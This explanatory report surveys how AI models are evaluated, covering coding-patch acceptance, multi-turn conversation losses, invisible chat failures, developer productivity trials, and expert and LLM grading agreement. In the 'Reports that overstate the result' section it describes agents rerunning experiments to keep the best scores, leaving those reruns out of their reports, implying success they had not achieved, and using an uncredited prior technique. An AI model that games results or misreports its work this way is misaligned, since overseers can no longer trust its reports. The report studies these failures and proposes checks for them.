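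METR also asked how close each patch was to being acceptable, to check whether fussy reviewing explained the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments. About 85% of the human patches were at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted everything above that mark as a pass, the models' scores were still only about half of their test scores, so quibbles over finishing touches can't explain the whole gap.

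The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

Models have improved a lot since METR's study, in which the newest model was Sonnet 4.5. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, but METR's study can't show how many of Mythos Preview's patches a maintainer would accept. A score that high also leaves little room for the benchmark to distinguish one model from the next.

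#### Why projects merge most agents' code anyway

In everyday use, people accept agents' code far more often than these studies suggest. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on a study of pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code. Projects merged 81.2% of agents' pull requests when one person handled them and 80.3% when several did.

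Part of the explanation is that METR allowed agents only one attempt, whereas they normally get another chance. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that agents' code tends to be merged when the agents respond to reviewers' comments and move towards what the reviewers want. The type of work also matters. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,000 pull requests by five coding agents. Changes to documentation and to the tools that build and check the software were the most likely to be merged, while bug fixes and performance improvements were the least likely. SWE-bench problems are closer to the difficult end of that range.

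People also choose what to delegate, and they may discard an agent's bad attempts before anyone else sees them. Someone working alone may merge code that a large project would send back. The 80% merge rate therefore measures what people and agents achieve together on tasks that people thought suitable, whereas METR's figure measures what an agent produces alone on an assigned task.

### Reports that overstate the result

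Agents usually submit their own account of the work they finish, and in the shadow evaluations these accounts were mostly honest. Kirgis and colleagues went through the agents' code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Subagents reported false results five times, and the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught all five. Nguyen reviewed the paper harshly but commended it for documenting its limitations.

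Agents were less honest about their results in a test by Epoch AI. Owen and Bye gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access, to try to match a machine-learning technique from a recent paper. No agent succeeded, but both models wrote reports implying that they had.

When their ideas didn't work, the agents reran nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Training involves chance, so scores vary even when nothing has changed. If the standard deviation is one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will be about 1.5 points above its true average. The transcripts show that both models knew that keeping the best results would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report left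 them out.

The reports also described the techniques in detail without making clear that the techniques had little effect or came from earlier work. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the original paper's gain. The figure fell to 15% once Owen and Bye excluded the reruns and accounted for how much the model's method slowed training.

GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, had probably seen the original paper during training. It searched the code it was given for the name of the paper's technique, built its own method on a partial copy of that technique, and never mentioned the source. A reader who didn't know the paper could have credited the model with a discovery.

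GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both projects. For CRUX it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result, so the difference doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of the model. It may come from the Epoch task's numerical target, which luck could help to reach, whereas rerunning an experiment would do little to impress a paper's reviewer. This is only a guess, because the two projects also used different instructions and harnesses. Giving the same model the same research task with and without a score to beat would test it.

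Owen and Bye leave open whether the models meant to cheat or were confused. Either way, a person has to check every claim, which removes part of the benefit of delegating the work. The check also has to be careful. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tester who skimmed some flagged solutions first blamed the automatic grader and only later saw that the model had misdescribed its own code.

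### Which of these faults a test could catch

Automatic graders miss these faults because they check the result only against what someone specified in advance. Nobody had written a test for whether a dataset suits a research question, whether the next programmer will understand the code, or whether a report mentions the runs that failed. Some of these tests would be fairly easy to write.

| Fault | What a program could check | What a person would still have to judge |
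|---|---|---|
| Ignored instructions | The page count, or whether the log contains a required step | Whether breaking the rule was sensible |
| Poor tests for a bug fix | Whether the new tests fail on the old code, as they should | Whether they cover the cases that matter |
| Unreported reruns | Whether the runs in the log match those in the report | Whether the reruns had a legitimate purpose |
| Results that depend on luck | The average score when evaluators rerun the method several times | Whether the improvement is worth having |
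| Old ideas presented as new | Whether similar methods appear in earlier papers | Whether the differences are important |
| Code that is hard to maintain | Formatting, and changes to files the task didn't involve | Whether the design suits the project |

Checks on honesty look especially worthwhile because they take little effort and don't require anyone to judge the quality of the research. Evaluators need the full log, though, since an agent that leaves reruns out of its report could also leave them out of a summary.

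Maintainability is harder to encode, but Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, tried to do so in FrontierCode, a benchmark published in June 2026. More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours writing tasks and rubrics for their own projects, according to AI Beat (2026). They don't have to repeat those 800 or more hours of work for each new model. The rubrics cover six aspects of a patch, including whether it works and whether it might break something else. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) gives the best score on the hardest group of tasks as 13.4%, by Claude Opus 4.8. This shows that rubrics can pick up weaknesses that ordinary tests miss, but it is weak evidence about typical patches because the tasks in that group are deliberately difficult.

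Developers can also train models on these checks. This does no harm if the check is the requirement itself, as with a page limit. But an agent rewarded for the amount of documentation will write a lot of it, which gives maintainers more to read.

Whether research is worth publishing is the hardest judgment to encode. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations listed many of the same faults as the human experts, but they mixed the fatal ones with minor complaints, and the agents treated them all alike. The reviewing subagent also rejected every draft it saw. Both papers were bad, so it may have recognised bad research or it may reject everything. Finding out would require testing it on papers that experts had accepted.

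## What appears when people use a model over many turns

Experts who grade finished work usually see what a model produced from a complete brief. In everyday use, people often start with a vague request, read the reply, then add a detail they forgot. Some faults arise only in this exchange, so tests that put the whole task in one prompt can't reveal them. For example, a model may guess a missing detail and keep using its guess after the user has supplied the real one.

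### Splitting one task over several messages

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much worse models perform when a user gives instructions over several messages. It splits the instructions for existing benchmark tasks into pieces, and another language model, playing the user, reveals at most one piece per message. In one task, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out when he will have 60. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers too early will probably say three hours, and then has to drop that answer to reach the correct one, five hours.

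Researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, with ten runs of each and more than 200,000 conversations in total. On average, scores were 39% lower when the instruction was spread over several turns than when the model received it all at once. This is a relative drop, so a score of 80 would fall to about 49.

Laban and colleagues also gave the models all the pieces as a list in a single message, to check whether the rewording was to blame. Scores were then 95% of the original, so rewording explains little of the drop. GPT-4.1's scores out of 100 show the pattern:

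| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | Pieces over several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The models' consistency fell more than their ability. Their 90th-percentile score on a task, which reflects their best runs, fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. A tester who has only one long conversation with a model may therefore see a good run or a bad one by chance. Removing most of the randomness from the model's output didn't solve the problem, because small differences in early replies still led to large differences later.

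Laban and colleagues identify several likely causes. Models often gave a full answer before they had the necessary information, and built on that answer even when it was wrong. They also relied too much on the first and last messages and too little on those in between. Longer replies led to worse results, probably because they contained more assumptions. The two reasoning models in the test, which work through a problem at length before answering, did no better than the others.

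Repeating all the earlier information in every message recovered some of the loss, but warning the model that the user might leave things out raised scores by only about 1%. The researchers advise users to ask the model for a summary of everything they have requested, then paste that summary into a new conversation.

The simulated users differed from real ones in ways that could have made the models perform better or worse than they would in real use. They always supplied everything the model needed and never changed their minds or gave up, so Laban and colleagues think real conversations probably go worse. The scoring also favoured the longer conversations, because a model received credit for its best attempt in any turn. However, when an answer was wrong, the simulated users gave the next piece of information without saying so, whereas a person might have objected.

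### How newer models do

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. The overall improvement may be smaller, because The Decoder describes the new drop as relative to scores with all the pieces in one message, and the original drop was about 36% on that baseline.

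In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 627 of these split tasks on five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, and the much older GPT-4o lost 19.3. These losses aren't directly comparable with the 33%, because they are in points and Li and colleagues graded only the final answer. Grok had the highest score with complete instructions but not the smallest loss, so a ranking based on single prompts may not hold in conversation. The study did not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which may lose less.

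Some models are already much steadier on other tests. *MIRAGE* (2026) examines how assistants that handle images use evidence from earlier in a conversation. On the paper's measure of degradation, GPT-5 lost 3.4% and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 11.8%, while five open models lost 43% to 100%.

In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses dialogues based on real patients' medical questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. But a patient's second question may be harder than the first, which could explain the drop. Laban and colleagues avoided this problem by testing models on the same tasks in one turn and over several turns.

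*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that even with access to documents, models did worse when a question arrived in pieces. Part of the loss came from the search, which returned different documents when the question was split.

### Whether the model's own replies are to blame

Li and colleagues edited finished conversations to test how much a model's earlier replies affect its later ones. They replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write the last reply again.

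Average scores rose only slightly, from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100, because the edit greatly improved results on some tasks and greatly worsened them on others. Scores rose 22 points on tasks that required commands to other software but fell 13 points on Python tasks, perhaps because the earlier drafts contained useful code. Among tasks marked either right or wrong, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

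Some of those failed replies might have succeeded on a second attempt even if nothing had been changed. Li and colleagues therefore regenerated the last reply in 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B, both with and without the edit. The edited versions scored about 36 points higher. This is good evidence that the earlier replies made the last one worse in those conversations, but the researchers had chosen conversations that had gone badly, so the typical effect is much smaller.

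They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had worse results than the single-prompt version. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. That figure overstates the benefit because each conversation had about six chances to improve by luck. Li and colleagues compared single replacements with unedited reruns on the 40 Qwen conversations and found an average gain of 8.5 points. The harmful replies weren't consistently the most recent ones, so a tester can't find them just by looking near the end.

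Beyer found that Claude kept misdescribing a sensor reading after being corrected. To investigate a fault like this by hand, a tester could replace Claude's earlier misstatements with neutral text. If the error then disappeared, those misstatements would be a likely cause.

The method could also help show whether long conversations reinforce a user's false beliefs. A tester could take a conversation in which the model agreed with a mistaken user early on, replace the agreement with a neutral reply, and see whether the model then corrects the user more often. Li and colleagues didn't test this, and their results come from tasks with answers a program can score, which are quite different from a discussion of someone's beliefs.

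### Failures that users don't mention

Users often give no sign that a conversation has gone wrong. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, Christopher Potts and Moritz Sudhof looked for such cases in WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access for letting researchers publish their conversations without their names.

The first version of the study, from March 2026, analysed 168,563 conversations in English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each one for overall quality and for 28 signs of success or trouble, such as a user correcting the model. It marked 18% of the conversations as failing to achieve the user's goal. In 78% of these failures, the user did not complain, correct the model or otherwise show that anything was wrong.

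The 78% partly reflects how short many WildChat conversations are. In 63.5% of them, the user sent only one message, so could not complain about the reply. Among failures in longer conversations, 54.7% were invisible, which is the better estimate of how often users stay silent when they could have objected.

The most common type was "the drift", in which ChatGPT pursued a goal related to but different from the user's. In "the confidence trap", it gave a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it. A company that looks only for complaints will miss these cases.

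Potts and Sudhof then had a stronger model, Claude Opus, reread 1,044 of the failures. It attributed 91% at least partly to the interaction, such as how the user expressed a request or how ChatGPT presented its answer, and not just a lack of ability. In 79%, ChatGPT gave an answer when it should have asked a question or pointed out an ambiguity. This resembles the early guessing that Laban and colleagues found, but with real users.

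#### How far to trust a language model's labels

All these percentages depend on a language model's judgment. Potts and Sudhof adjusted the labelling procedure using 60 conversations they had reviewed by hand. Each then read another 100 alongside Claude's analysis. They considered the labels accurate and found that Claude caught problems they tended to overlook. But Claude's analysis may have influenced their judgment, and labelling a sample without seeing that analysis would be a stronger check.

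Invisible failures are also hard for human readers to judge. The user said nothing about the problem, so the reader has to infer what the user wanted. Some of these users may have been satisfied with an answer that looks poor to an outsider.

The failure rate seems to depend heavily on the labelling procedure. A revised version of the study, which used a new procedure with Claude Opus 4.6 as the annotator, found failures in 41.7% of a sample of 2,000 single-message WildChat conversations, more than twice the rate in the first version. The samples differ, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap. The share of failures that were invisible hardly changed, at 79%, so that result is more robust than the failure rate.

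In the first version of their paper, Potts and Sudhof used Claude Opus's rereading to estimate that 94% of the interaction failures would persist even with a more capable model. For the revised version, they had newer models answer the 2,000 opening messages, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Such a large fall is hard to reconcile with the estimate, even though the experiment covers only first replies and Opus 4.6 labelled its own answers as well as those of other models.

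Answering without asking a clarifying question is not always a fault. The annotator still found this behaviour in 21.7% of the newer Claude Sonnet's replies, but fewer than 10% of its replies failed, so more than half of the replies that skipped a question were good enough by the annotator's own standard. Answering a question takes the user time, and a reasonable guess that the user can easily correct may be better. Asking users immediately after a conversation what they wanted, and whether they got it, would help separate harmless guesses from damaging ones.

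### Trials with experienced developers

Users' reports can also be wrong, even about something as basic as whether a model saves them time. A randomised trial can check these reports by choosing at random when people may use the model and comparing the results.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, run at METR with 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

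Tasks took the developers 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38%.

This is a reason to be cautious about a tester's overall impression. The developers knew their projects well, were reasonably good at forecasting how long individual tasks would take, and had used AI throughout the study, yet they were wrong about whether it helped or hindered them. Practice did not clearly make them faster with AI during their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

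The researchers used screen recordings to get some idea of how developers spent their time. They labelled 143 hours of video by hand, at intervals of about ten seconds, and used the 84 hours that met their quality checks. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They were also idle somewhat more often. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

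Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. AI was unreliable and had trouble with such large projects. The developers already knew the code very well and had unwritten knowledge that the AI didn't use. They were also too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. The evidence for each explanation is weak because the researchers had to divide a small study into even smaller groups.

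The main result applies to these developers and the tools of early 2025. Someone starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code might have saved time even then. The developers also knew when they were allowed to use AI and reported their own working times, although other outcome measures showed a similar slowdown.

#### The second trial

METR (2026) tried to update the result with a larger trial that began in August 2025. It involved 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks.

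| Developers | Start of trial | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates for the second trial suggest that AI now saved time, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take a person twenty. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made developers less willing to do tedious work by hand.

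METR therefore thinks the trial probably underestimates the benefit of AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the trial, gives some support for this. TFD estimates that AI saved 6% of working time across all the tasks, but 12% on those that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. If developers mostly held back tasks of that kind, the average saving on their normal work would be higher than 6%. The trial can't show how much higher, because nobody timed the tasks they held back.

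Surveys don't require people to work without AI, but they again rely on self-assessment. In a survey by METR (2026), published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The earlier date falls within METR's first trial, in which developers believed that AI was speeding them up but were actually slower. Value isn't the same as speed, so both results could be right. But METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group, and METR suspects that the highest estimates are exaggerated.

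### When the model and its users change during a trial

METR's difficulties are common in this kind of research. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the experience of 16 practitioners who have measured how access to AI affects people's performance. Most of their studies were randomised trials, and the most common subject was biology, including whether AI could help someone cause harm. The median study had 110 participants.

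The problem most specific to language models is that the model can change during the study. One practitioner preparing a cybersecurity trial noticed that a model had started refusing requests it used to accept, although its name was the same. If everyone receives such an update at the same time, the comparison between people with and without AI can still be fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If only some participants receive it, the researchers are unknowingly averaging over two products.

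A complete beginner may get little out of a model today and much more after six months of practice, so a trial can underestimate what the model will eventually allow people to do. This matters especially for safety, because a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what users may achieve with it in two years, and a trial that lasts an afternoon doesn't measure that. Repeating the trial later with a new model doesn't isolate the new model's effect, because the participants will probably have become better at using AI in the meantime.

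Keeping AI away from the control group is also difficult. Participants with an internet connection can open a chatbot in another tab, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't get the experimental drug elsewhere. Even honest participants may use AI without thinking about it, because many ordinary programs now include it. Researchers also can't hide from participants whether they have the model, so some of the measured effect may come from what participants expect AI to do for them.

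The practitioners suggested several remedies:

| Problem | Possible remedy | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model changes | The developer keeps one version available for the whole study | Researchers depend on the developer's cooperation |
| Participants differ in skill | Train everyone first, or balance the groups by experience | The results may not apply to untrained users |
| The control group uses AI | Provide restricted laptops, or let people admit it afterwards without penalty | Tight restrictions make the work less realistic |
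| Participants know who has AI | Hide this from the people who grade the work | The participants' expectations can still affect how they work |

The interviews show that these problems occur, but not how often they spoil a result. Paskov and colleagues found the practitioners mostly through recommendations from other interviewees, and only one practitioner worked at an AI company. They held the interviews in July and August 2025, before METR's second trial showed how strongly some people would resist working without AI.

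One practitioner suggests choosing a new tool's first users at random, which could reduce that resistance. Companies often release a tool in stages because they can't give it to everybody at once. Those still waiting would form a control group, and nobody would have to give up a tool they already had. The trial would compare the new model with whatever people were using before, which is usually the comparison a company wants when it is thinking of switching.

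## Grading by experts, and how far experts agree

Two experts may give the same work very different marks, even when researchers hide who or what produced it. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the head of a German supermarket chain asks for a one-page memo recommending one of three ways to grow. Two specialists rated the same AI-written memo on five qualities, each out of 5, and one specialist's ratings averaged 4.2 while the other's averaged 1.8. They nearly agreed when they checked the memo against a list of eight things it should contain, with one counting 2 and the other 1.5.

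EuroExec is a benchmark of 413 business questions. Experts spent more than 4,000 hours grading six language models' answers by hand, and the paper reports in detail how much the graders disagreed.

### Rubrics, checklists and rankings

The experts graded every answer in three ways. They scored it from 1 to 5 on a rubric of five qualities: knowledge of the field, fit with local rules and customs, reasoning, communication, and how practical the advice was. They marked each item on a checklist written for the question as a hit, a partial hit or a miss. They also ranked the answers by preference.

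| Instrument | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | It uses the same scale for every question and shows which qualities are weak | A 4 from one grader may mean the same as a 3 from another |
| Checklist | It leaves less room for taste, because graders look for specific content | It penalises a good answer that takes an approach the checklist's author didn't think of |
| Ranking | It isn't affected if one grader is stricter than another | It doesn't show whether even the best answer is good enough |

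Epoch AI's rubrics for its own tasks were closer to EuroExec's checklists.

### Blinding, shuffling and a second grader

Arnal and colleagues removed the models' names so experts couldn't favour a company they liked. They also shuffled the answers to each question. Without shuffling, an expert might notice that the third answer always came from the same model, and a model whose answers always followed weak ones might look better than it was.

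Neither precaution hides a model's style. GPT-5.5's answers were exceptionally long, for example, so an expert who had graded dozens might have started to recognise them. Evaluators can check for this by asking graders at the end to guess which model wrote each answer.

A second expert graded each answer independently. Double grading reduces the effect of a careless or unusual mark and shows how much a score depends on the grader. But when two experts disagree, it takes a third expert to tell which of their marks is unusual.

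### Measuring agreement with Kendall's tau

Cohen's kappa suits labels such as "failure" and "no failure". For rankings, researchers often use Kendall's tau. They take every possible pair of answers and check whether both graders put the two in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It is 0 if the graders agree on as many pairs as they disagree on.

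Suppose one expert ranks four answers A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C. The experts disagree about the order of A and B and of C and D, but agree on the other four of the six pairs, so tau is (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. Both experts prefer A and B to C and D, but they disagree about which answer is best.

If there are no ties, the share of pairs that two experts rank in the same order is (1 + tau) / 2. A tau of 0.33 therefore means that they agree on about two pairs out of three, compared with one out of two by chance.

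### The EuroExec results

Arnal and colleagues chose 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management, using their CVs and interviews. The experts wrote questions based on cases they had worked on. Each model received a question as a single prompt, without tools or files. Two experts from the relevant field then graded all six answers, which took each expert about five hours per question. Grading the answers to all 413 questions therefore took about 4,100 hours.

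An answer counted as solving the question if it averaged at least 3 on the rubric and met at least 60% of the checklist, with a partly met item counting as half. For 33 questions, the question's author also wrote an ideal answer, and two other experts graded it blind alongside the models' answers.

| Who answered | Solved, all 413 questions | Solved, 33 questions | Rubric score, 33 questions | Checklist met, 33 questions |
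|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | – | 92.4% | 4.33 | 94.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 39.4% | 4.04 | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 33.3% | 3.80 | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 21.2% | 3.62 | 46.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 24.2% | 3.50 | 45.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 12.1% | 3.16 | 37.8% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 13.6% | 3.05 | 36.9% |

The paper's summary compares the experts' result with Fable 5's score of 56.9% on all 413 questions. The experts answered only 33 of those questions, and Fable 5 solved 39.4% of the same 33, so the gap on the shared questions is wider.

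#### Why experts can disagree while the ranking stays stable

Two experts who ranked the same six answers often put them in different orders:

| Basis of the ranking | Tau between two experts | Tau between an LLM judge and one expert |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Rubric scores | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Checklist | 0.43 | 0.51 |

Ignoring ties, two experts ranked about 67% of the pairs the same way when they stated a preference and about 72% when they used the checklist. Agreement was higher with the checklist probably because checking whether a memo contains a risk assessment takes less personal judgement than deciding whether the memo is well reasoned.

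Yet the ranking of the models was stable. Arnal and colleagues drew random samples of the questions and tested whether each model's rubric score was reliably higher than that of the model just below it. With 100 questions, the median p-value (the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if the two models were equally good) had fallen to 0.01 for every neighbouring pair, though about half of the samples gave weaker evidence. The researchers consider 150 questions more than enough.

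These results are compatible because differences between individual experts' judgements largely cancel out over many questions. Suppose experts prefer model A's answer to model B's 60% of the time, and each judgement is independent. Two experts will then agree about a given pair of answers only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). But if one expert judges each of 150 questions, model A will win about 90 of them, give or take 6, and will come out ahead overall about 99% of the time.

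Each model's answers also vary in quality, so the better of two models often gives the worse answer. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) examined answers from Arena, a website where visitors compare models. Differences between the models' average scores explained only 9% of the variance in accuracy scores, and the rest came from differences among answers from the same model.

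Averaging doesn't remove a bias that graders share. If most of the experts are too easily impressed by confident writing, a model that writes confidently will gain across many questions, and another 4,000 hours of grading won't correct that. The random samples also came from the same 47 experts, so they can't show that a different 47 would produce the same ranking. As a partial check, Arnal and colleagues compared their ten strictest graders with their ten most lenient. Both groups ranked the models much as the full panel did, although the strict group's grades didn't clearly separate Fable 5 from GPT-5.5.

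The average is therefore a safer guide for a company choosing a model than one expert's grade is for a manager judging a single memo. In the supermarket example, the memo met the rubric threshold under one specialist's grading but not under the other's.

Some of the disagreement may also reflect real differences of professional opinion, such as how much risk a company should accept. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that researchers should study disagreement among experts instead of treating it only as an error in the data. Researchers can separate opinion from carelessness by having the same experts regrade some answers several weeks later. If experts repeat their own verdicts but still differ from their colleagues, they probably have different standards, and averaging their grades will hide that difference. EuroExec's experts were fairly consistent across their own three instruments,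 with tau between 0.67 and 0.77. But they probably filled in all three after the same reading, so their consistency doesn't show whether they would reach the same verdict a month later.

#### How far behind the experts are the models?

The solve rates depend heavily on how Arnal and colleagues selected the questions. They accepted a question only after Claude Haiku 4.5 had answered it five times and Gemini Flash 3.5 had graded the answers against the checklist. If the answers met more than 60% of the checklist on average, its writer had to revise the question, the checklist or both. This took about 30 attempts per question.

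The 60% limit is also the checklist score at which an answer counts as solving a question. The filter removed questions on which Haiku 4.5 would typically have reached that score, so Fable 5 could probably handle more than 56.9% of the questions executives normally ask. The filter may also have affected the ranking, because questions that one Claude model fails may be especially hard for other Claude models. Fable 5 did fall from first to second on the hardest group of questions.

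Rewriting the checklist can also lower the models' scores without making the question harder. The supermarket question asks for a one-page memo. Its checklist requires a breakdown of the investment for each of five years, a comparison of labour costs with and without entering Italy, and the risk to the company's reputation from job cuts, which the question never mentions. Good advisers might differ on which of these to include in a single page. OpenAI's engineers found a similar fault in SWE-Bench Pro.

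The human experts had an advantage because they wrote the questions and checklists as well as the ideal answers. They knew what the graders would look for, so it isn't surprising that their answers met 94.9% of the checklist items. On the general rubric, they led Fable 5 by much less, 4.33 to 4.04.

The rankings are stronger evidence that the human answers were better. Graders ranked the human answer first 74% of the time, compared with about 14% expected by chance among seven answers. But the checklist may have influenced their preferences. A fairer comparison would give the questions to other experts who hadn't seen the checklists.

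The experts who contributed had professional experience in their fields, but their pay followed typical rates for early-career jobs, so some may have had less experience than the executives whose decisions the questions describe.

All five authors work for Sovrano AI. Their team recruited the experts, and the company may benefit from the conclusion that automated grading can't replace such a panel, so the paper's treatment of its LLM judge deserves a close look.

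#### The LLM judge agreed with the experts better than they did with each other

Arnal and colleagues had DeepSeek v4-Pro grade the full set of answers with the same three instruments. Its rankings agreed with an individual expert's (tau between 0.47 and 0.51) more closely than a second expert's did. Arnal and colleagues call it "wrong-headed" to conclude that DeepSeek represents the average person better than a single evaluator does. They attribute the higher agreement to DeepSeek's wider spread of scores. On the rubric, DeepSeek gave Fable 5 an average of 4.54 and Mistral Large 2.72, while the experts gave them 4.14 and 3.04.

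This explanation doesn't work, because tau depends only on the order of the answers. If a judge doubles the distance between all its scores, the order stays the same and so does tau. The one exception is ties, because a grader who gives two answers the same score hasn't ordered them, and a judge that makes finer distinctions will have fewer such pairs. But the judge also agreed better with the experts' stated preferences, which were direct rankings, where scores have no spread and ties should be rare.

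A more likely explanation is that the judge was more consistent. Suppose each expert's verdict combines a shared view with some personal variation. Personal variation from both experts then affects how well they agree, whereas agreement between an expert and a consistent judge is affected mainly by the expert's variation. Any consistent grader that captures enough of the shared view will therefore agree with individual experts better than the experts agree with each other. This is an advantage for ranking models, and the judge's rubric and checklist scores did put the six models in the same order as the experts' scores.

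Arnal and colleagues have a better argument about the scores themselves. The judge's checklist scores were lower than the experts' for every model, by 0.9 percentage points for Fable 5 and 10.6 for Mistral Large, so a fixed pass mark would give different pass rates depending on whether the judge or the experts did the grading. Arnal and colleagues also tested only one judge, and another might make different errors, so teams need rules for validating a judge before they rely on it.

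Agreement also varies by field. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well models find hypotheses, compared an LLM judge's ranking of 16 models with one based on 1,500 expert judgements. Tau was 0.97 in financial analysis but 0.53 in biomedical science, although the top three models were the same in both rankings. These figures aren't comparable with EuroExec's 0.47 to 0.51 because they are for rankings of models after many judgements, whereas EuroExec's are for rankings of the answers to one question.

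### What one extreme grader can do

A grader with very unusual standards has little effect on the results of a large group but can have a large effect on those of a pair. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues had 47 volunteers from several professions rate ten models' answers to 62 questions, which produced 29,140 ratings (*Response drift across frontier large language models*, 2026). The volunteers rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how faithful it was to a reference answer by experts. The researchers converted the ratings into a deviation, from 0% for a perfect match to 100% for no match.

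One volunteer, Participant 3, was furthest from the reference answers in 68.4% of the 620 combinations of model and question. The next most extreme volunteer was furthest in 11.1%. Yet leaving out Participant 3 changed no model's average by more than 0.5 percentage points.

When 47 people grade the same answers, each accounts for about 2% of the average. A grader who scores about 24 points away from everyone else, roughly one step on the five-point scale, moves the average by half a point. With only two graders, the same difference would move it by about 12 points. EuroExec also had 47 experts, but only two graded each answer, so one grader can shift the score for a single answer much more than the overall averages.

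The volunteers agreed well with each other, with an intraclass correlation of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement). But they were all comparing answers with the same reference, so their agreement doesn't show that they were measuring quality. Eight of the ten models, including GPT-5.2, had average deviations of 78% to 81%, or "mostly unfaithful" on the rating scale. Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer could get a low rating for differing from the reference in structure or emphasis.

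The blinding was also weak. Each volunteer collected all 620 answers from the models' websites before the model names were hidden for rating, so some may have remembered which model wrote an answer. This might help explain the high agreement. Such agreement is surprising because volunteers who collect their own answers will often be rating different texts.

### Votes from the public

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so some evaluators ask the public instead. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, a visitor writes a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer, a tie or "both are bad", and then learns the models' names. Arena combines the votes into a public ranking.

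#### What voters reward

Voting takes much less time than the five hours a EuroExec expert spent on a question, and many voters won't check the facts in an answer. According to *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), rankings based on preferences tend to reward answers that seem helpful and do less to penalise errors or dishonesty.

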